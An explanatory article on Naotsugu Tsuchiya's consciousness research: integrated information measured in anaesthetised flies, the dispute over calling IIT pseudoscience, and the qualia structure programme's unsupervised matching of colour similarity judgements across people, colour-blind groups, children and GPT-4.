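### Flies under anaesthesia

The fly experiment came closer to the theory's own calculation. In *Integrated information structure collapses with anesthetic loss of conscious arousal* (2021), Leung, Cohen and colleagues analysed recordings from 13 fruit flies, first awake and then under the anaesthetic isoflurane. A probe running from each fly's eye towards the centre of its brain provided 15 channels. The researchers converted each signal to "on" when it was above its median and "off" otherwise, then took all 1,365 possible sets of four channels. For each set, they used IIT 3.0 software to calculate Φ itself, along with 15 values, written φ, for the individual subsets of those channels. They call these 15 values the "integrated information structure".

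Φ fell under anaesthesia in 12 of the 13 flies, and the structure collapsed across the brain. A classifier using the structure was about nine percentage points more accurate than one using Φ alone at identifying whether a given fly was awake. This advantage disappeared when the researchers trained the classifiers on 12 flies and tested them on the thirteenth. That matters for possible medical uses, because doctors often have no earlier recording of a brain-injured patient to compare with.

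The single channels showed the greatest relative drop under anaesthesia. Leung and colleagues had expected the largest drop in the largest subsets, because anaesthesia disrupts long-range communication. The single channels alone also distinguished waking from anaesthesia about as well as Φ did. However, integration within a single channel is not a well-developed idea, and the drop may only mean that each signal had become less predictable from its own past. The structure still performed well without the single channels, so they don't explain the main result.

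The positive values of Φ suggest that feedback exists throughout the fly brain, including regions that many researchers regard as mostly feedforward. But Leung and colleagues estimated the table of probabilities by observing the brain, not by forcing it into each state. They illustrate the problem with two flies that see the same thing. Activity in one would predict activity in the other, so the calculation could treat them as a single integrated system. Unrecorded neurons could likewise make the four channels appear more integrated than they are.

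Leung and colleagues say their results can neither confirm nor refute IIT, since nobody knows whether flies are conscious and the study leaves out parts of the theory. A fall in Φ would also mean little if most other measures of brain activity fell too. Tsuchiya has since tried to address this. In a talk announced by the University of Tsukuba (2024), he described comparing theory-based measures with more than 7,700 others in a registered report, a format in which a journal reviews the plan before the results are known. *PLoS Biology* accepted the plan for the fly version in October 2022, according to Qualia Structure's *Research Area Newsletter (No. 5)* (2023).

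A study from outside the group also supports the basic prediction. Onoda (2026), in *Collapse of local circuit integrated information Φ during NREM sleep*, reports that Φ in small circuits of the cortex falls during non-REM sleep, when people are often unconscious. Φ fell most when the neurons went quiet together, which again raises the question of whether a simpler measure would do as well.

### The charge of pseudoscience

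Besides testing Tononi's theory, Tsuchiya co-presented at a school on consciousness that Tononi organised in Venice in 2018. In April 2025, he, Tononi, Koch and Oizumi were among 22 authors who defended IIT in *Nature Neuroscience*.

The dispute began in September 2023, when 124 researchers signed an open letter calling IIT "pseudoscience". They were reacting to press coverage of a Cogitate Consortium experiment that tested predictions from IIT and a rival theory. According to The New York Times (2025), the critics argued that the experiment had not tested the fundamental parts of IIT. They also objected that if every system that integrates information is conscious, even plants might be conscious to some degree. In a longer commentary, *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (2025), they argued that IIT's core claims are "untestable even in principle".

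According to an earlier argument against IIT, an engineer could in principle replace any network that has feedback with a feedforward one that gives the same responses to the same inputs. According to IIT, the first could be conscious and the second could not. But both would give identical reports about their experience, so no experiment that relies on reports could show that IIT is right about them. In 2020, Tsuchiya and other researchers criticised the argument's philosophical assumptions. The two sides disagree about whether reports and behaviour are the only evidence that counts, or whether scientists can confirm a theory in humans and then trust it in cases they cannot check.

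Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*, reply that IIT accounts for experience "in objective, testable terms" and is supported by decades of mathematical and empirical work. They also argue that the attack reveals a crisis in computational functionalism, the view that consciousness depends on the computations a system performs. Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025), in *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, assess the charge separately and consider what the field can learn from it.

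The Monash experiments tested predictions that could have failed, which is hard to reconcile with calling IIT "pseudoscience". If Φ had risen in the anaesthetised flies, that would have counted against IIT, at least as a guide to arousal. But the critics' narrower objection is to the claim that experience is *identical* to a cause-effect structure. Neither experiment tests that claim, because someone who thought integrated information merely accompanies consciousness would have predicted the same results.

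### Conscious machines

Tsuchiya has said less about consciousness in machines than in brains. His Monash University profile lists among his research questions whether there will be conscious machines and how anyone could test for them, and in 2016 he gave a public talk called "From Neural Basis of Consciousness to Artificial Consciousness". In 2015 he had joined a Japanese project, led by his friend Ryota Kanai, that aimed to use IIT to work towards artificial consciousness. In a statement quoted in ICT Career's *Locals looking for artificial consciousness*, Tsuchiya said there were "no agreed criteria" for judging whether an artificial intelligence is conscious, and that the project was using IIT to assess the level and content of consciousness. He did not say whether he expected any machine to be judged conscious.

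## What is the qualia structure programme, and what has he helped to organise in Japan?

IIT goes straight from experience to a cause-effect structure in the brain, and Tsuchiya has looked for a way to get there in smaller steps. In *A relational approach to consciousness*, Tsuchiya and Saigo (2021) propose that researchers work out the structure of experience, then the structure of information in the brain, and then measure how similar the two are. The qualia structure programme is mostly about the first step, and the Monash work on Φ belongs to the second.

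The programme relies on experiences being easier to compare than to describe. Nobody can explain the redness of red to someone who has never seen it, but almost anyone can say that red looks more like orange than like blue. So researchers show people many pairs of colours, ask how similar the colours in each pair look, and turn the answers into distances, with shorter distances for more similar colours. The pattern of distances is the qualia structure, or at least the part of it that an experiment can measure.

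The same method works for sounds, tastes and smells. Hendren and colleagues point out that it gets harder with richer experiences. People can compare two faces by size, colour or mood, for example, and a single similarity rating mixes these together.

### The Yoneda lemma

Tsuchiya's argument for describing a quale by its relations comes from category theory, a branch of mathematics about objects and the "arrows" that relate them. Every object has an arrow to itself, and if one arrow goes from A to B and another from B to C, there is also one from A to C. Numbers with the relation "less than or equal to" are a simple example.

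It follows from the Yoneda lemma that two objects in a category are equivalent exactly when all their relations to the other objects correspond in a consistent way. Similarly, if a station's name is missing from a railway map, someone who knows all its connections can usually identify it without knowing anything about the building. Tsuchiya and Saigo want to characterise red through its relations in the same way. They compare it to a black hole, which astronomers study through its effects on its neighbours.

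Tsuchiya and Saigo try the idea on a well-known illusion, a picture of a chequerboard with a shadow across it. Two squares are physically the same grey, but one looks much darker. They point out that the two squares relate differently to the squares around them, and predict that the two will look the same once those differences are gone. With four neighbouring squares painted white, Saigo saw the two as the same, while Tsuchiya found them much more alike but could still tell them apart. With all the surroundings gone, the two squares look the same to most people. This illustrates the idea but hardly tests it, since the effect of context on brightness was already known, and Tsuchiya and Saigo don't claim to have a new explanation.

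The lemma is proven, but it applies to experiences only if they form a category, which still has to be shown. In their simplest example, Tsuchiya and Saigo draw an arrow between two experiences if their colours are "nearly indistinguishable". In a category, an arrow from A to B and another from B to C must combine into an arrow from A to C, and these arrows don't always do so. In a long row of shades from red to orange, each may be nearly indistinguishable from the next, while the two ends clearly differ. *Enriched category as a model of qualia structure* (2022) replaces these yes-or-no arrows with degrees of similarity, for which a version of the lemma also holds.

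A bigger gap between the theorem and the experiments is that the lemma requires every relation an object has, while an experiment usually records one kind of relation among a few dozen items. The lemma also compares objects within a single category. That suits one of Tsuchiya and Saigo's questions, whether red looks the same at the centre of a person's vision as at the edge, because the same person has both experiences. It doesn't directly cover comparisons between two people, since nobody can rate how similar their own red is to someone else's.

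Matteo complains in a mathematics forum post, *No, the Yoneda lemma doesn't solve the problem of qualia*, that the lemma is the "object of many misunderstandings". The lemma is probably best seen as a motivation for collecting similarity judgements, which would be worth having even without it.

### Matching two people without colour names

Tsuchiya and Oizumi's group tries to match the structures of two people's judgements using only the distances within each structure, without labels showing which stimulus each judgement is about. The usual method does use these labels, comparing one person's answers about a red patch with the other's answers about the same patch. The group removes them because matching by stimulus assumes that the patch gives both people corresponding experiences, which is the question being studied.

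Suppose one person's distances are 1 between red and orange, 3 between orange and blue, and 4 between red and blue. Another person has three unlabelled experiences, p, q and r. The distance from q to r is 1, from p to q is 3, and from p to r is 4. Red and orange are the only pair at distance 1, so they must be q and r in some order, which leaves p as blue. Orange is 3 away from blue, so it must be q, and red must be r. This is the only one of the six possible matchings that fits all three distances.

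With 93 colours there are about 10¹⁴⁴ possible matchings, and real judgements never agree perfectly. The group uses a method called Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport, which looks for the matching with the smallest total mismatch:

mismatch = Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl

Here D_ij is the distance between colours i and j in the first structure, and D′_kl is the distance between items k and l in the second. Γ_ik is the weight of the pairing between i and k, and the sum covers every combination of i, j, k and l. The search can get stuck on a mediocre solution, so the computer runs it from many starting points and keeps the best result. The researchers restore the colour labels only after this, to check whether red was matched with red.

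The method works only if the structure is uneven. If colours formed a perfectly regular wheel, turning the wheel would leave every distance between colours unchanged, so many matchings would fit equally well. The method could not then detect a person whose colour experiences were all shifted round the wheel.

### Is one person's red another's?

In Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), Tsuchiya and Oizumi applied the method to judgements of 93 colours from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people, most of whom probably had some form of red-green colour blindness. No participant judged more than 162 of the 4,371 possible pairs, which included each colour paired with itself, so the researchers pooled the answers of 128 people at a time. They then matched one group's structure to another's, repeating each comparison with 20 random pairs of groups.

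| Groups compared | Correct colour is the best match | Among the best three | Among the best five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical and typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind and colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical and colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

In the example that Kawakita and colleagues show in detail, the distances of the typical and colour-blind groups had a correlation of 0.66, so a conventional comparison would have shown them to be fairly similar. The match in the third row still failed, probably because reds and greens lie close together for colour-blind people. Variety among colour-blind people cannot explain the failure, because their groups matched one another well.

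The pooled data can't show whether any two individuals match. A few people with unusual colour experiences would go unnoticed in a group of 128. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that matching individuals would take more than 4,000 judgements from each person, and the University of Tokyo promised follow-up studies of this kind in a press release. Togashi, Tsuchiya, Oizumi and colleagues have since written a preprint on the subject, *Robust individual alignment of color qualia structures* (2026).

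Kawakita and colleagues say only that matching structures are necessary for having the same experience. They also warn that similarity judgements may reflect what people know about colours, such as their names, as well as how colours look. Press coverage went further. IAI's *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken* quotes *New Scientist* as calling the study "the strongest evidence yet" that people share the same colour experiences.

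### Colour in children

Young children are a good test of that worry because they are still learning colour names. Yusuke Moriguchi, a developmental psychologist at Kyoto University, worked with Tsuchiya and others on a version of the task that needs very little language. According to Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025), Japanese children aged 3 to 12, Chinese children aged 6 to 8, and Japanese adults used a touch panel or computer to rate pairs drawn from nine colours on a four-point scale from "very similar" to "very dissimilar". Nine colours make only 36 different pairs, which is manageable for a small child, but only about half of the three-year-olds completed the touch-panel version and gave reliable answers.

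The structures were very similar across ages and in both countries. Ratings of some pairs shifted gradually towards the adult pattern as children got older. Moriguchi said the team was surprised by the consistency, given how much children's use of colour names changes over the same years.

Bosten and Franklin (2025) raise three objections in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*. The first is that researchers had already been mapping colour similarity in children and adults for decades, so the main novelty is the word "qualia". The second is that the task can't isolate experience, because models of basic colour signals early in the visual system already account well for such ratings.

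Their third objection is about the shifts with age. Bosten and Franklin simulated children by adding noise to real adults' ratings. They replaced 20 per cent of the answers with random ones for a simulated three-year-old, falling to 5 per cent for a twelve-year-old, and made the remaining ratings more variable at younger ages. This reproduced the age differences. On a four-point scale, a careless answer about a pair near the bottom can only raise its rating, so children who answer less consistently get a higher average even if they see the colours exactly as adults do.

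Moriguchi, Tsuchiya and colleagues published a one-page reply eight days later. Monash University lists it under the title "Children's color qualia structure is similar to adults'", which restates their main conclusion. The noise argument supports that conclusion, because if the differences between children and adults are only noise, the two groups are more alike than the study suggested. But it undermines the claim that colour experience changes subtly with age.

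The second objection is harder to answer, and it also applies to the larger colour study. Red-green colour blindness usually begins in the cone cells of the retina, so one could predict the failed match from the eye alone. It is plausible that a difference that starts in the retina still leads to a difference in experience, but the ratings alone don't establish this.

### Why matching is not enough

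Even a perfect match between two structures would not prove that the experiences are the same. Three towns on a straight road can be 1, 3 and 4 kilometres apart, matching the distances between red, orange and blue in the example above, but towns have no experiences. Tsuchiya and Saigo discuss a similar objection about an unfamiliar creature called Karl, who finds one shape more like a second than a third. We can't tell from his judgements alone whether he is experiencing shades of red, shades of green or smells.

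They answer that a few relations leave many possibilities open, while a large enough collection would narrow them down. They add that brain damage can remove all colour from part of a person's vision, but that no clinical report describes a patient who lost only red. This might mean that colours depend on one another to exist, or just that the brain cells for different colours lie close together.

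The group's own research shows that adding relations within colour is not enough. *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures of humans and large language models* reports on colour judgements by GPT-4, one of OpenAI's earlier models. GPT-4's similarity structure matched that of people with typical colour vision, while the structure of colour-blind people matched neither. Kawakita and colleagues treat this as a warning and do not claim that language models are conscious or have human qualia. They suggest extending the comparisons across the senses, so that a colour's place in the structure also depends on its relations to sounds and other experiences. This would make a false match less likely, but a system that had learned enough about how people compare things might still produce one.

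Some of Tsuchiya's work goes beyond measurement. *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness* (Lee-Youngzie, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach that defines the redness of red by its relations to other colour experiences. If a quale consists only of its relations, a complete match in those relations would guarantee the same experience. But critics can raise a problem the mathematician Max Newman posed in 1928. Given enough objects of any kind, some relations among them will form the required pattern, so we can learn little about what the objects are from the pattern alone.

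In their 2026 chapter, Hendren, Grasso, Ellia and Tononi offer IIT as a solution. They call Tsuchiya's method "extrinsic", because it compares an experience with others, and IIT's "intrinsic", because it begins with the structure inside a single experience. In their view, red resembles orange because the two experiences have similar internal structures, and the measured relations follow from these more basic structures.

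The qualia structure programme could help IIT in return. IIT's method starts with introspection, which works best for experiences that people can break into parts. In *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure*, Grasso, Hendren and Tononi (2026) analyse visual space into "spots" that overlap and contain one another, and argue that grid-like networks in the visual cortex could produce the same pattern of causes and effects. Redness has no noticeable parts, so IIT's account of colour is only a guess that each colour corresponds to the causal structure of a small, densely connected group of neurons.

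Hendren and colleagues suggest working backwards from the similarity data. Researchers would identify the neurons that support the experience of each colour, calculate their causal structures, and check whether the distances between those structures reproduce the similarities people report. Any feature of the structures that produces the match would be a candidate for what a colour experience is. Oizumi's matching method could supply the distances, since the current version of IIT has no standard way to compare two structures. So far this is only a plan, because nobody has identified the right groups of neurons and the calculations are very demanding.

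The chapter is for *Qualia Structure*, a book that Tsuchiya and Oizumi are editing for Springer Nature. Hendren and colleagues posted the chapter in August 2026 as submitted for publication, so the book was not yet out.

### Grants, schools and the Tokyo conference

The programme Tsuchiya directs has a government grant that runs until 2028 and follows an earlier one from 2020 to 2023. Both came from Transformative Research Areas, a scheme that funds groups of laboratories to develop a field together. In their colour paper, Kawakita and colleagues acknowledge separate awards to Tsuchiya and Oizumi in each round, and Australian funding for Tsuchiya's part of the work.

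A summer school on qualia structure and IIT took place in 2025. Monash University lists Tsuchiya as a lecturer at three earlier schools in Japan, which were summer schools on awareness in 2015 and 2017 and an autumn school on computational neuroscience in Nagano in 2016. It also lists his old friend Kanai and the IIT researcher Larissa Albantakis as lecturers at the 2017 school.

The University of Tokyo hosted ASSC 27, the field's main international conference, in July 2024. About 770 people attended, and researchers submitted nearly 600 abstracts. The programme, ASSC (2024), lists Kanai as chair and Tsuchiya as a speaker, not an organiser. On 3 July, Tsuchiya was first author of a talk on how activity in the cortex relates to overall states of consciousness. On 5 July, he joined Oizumi and three others in a symposium on structural approaches to consciousness. Oizumi taught a three-hour tutorial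 on matching qualia structures on the opening day.
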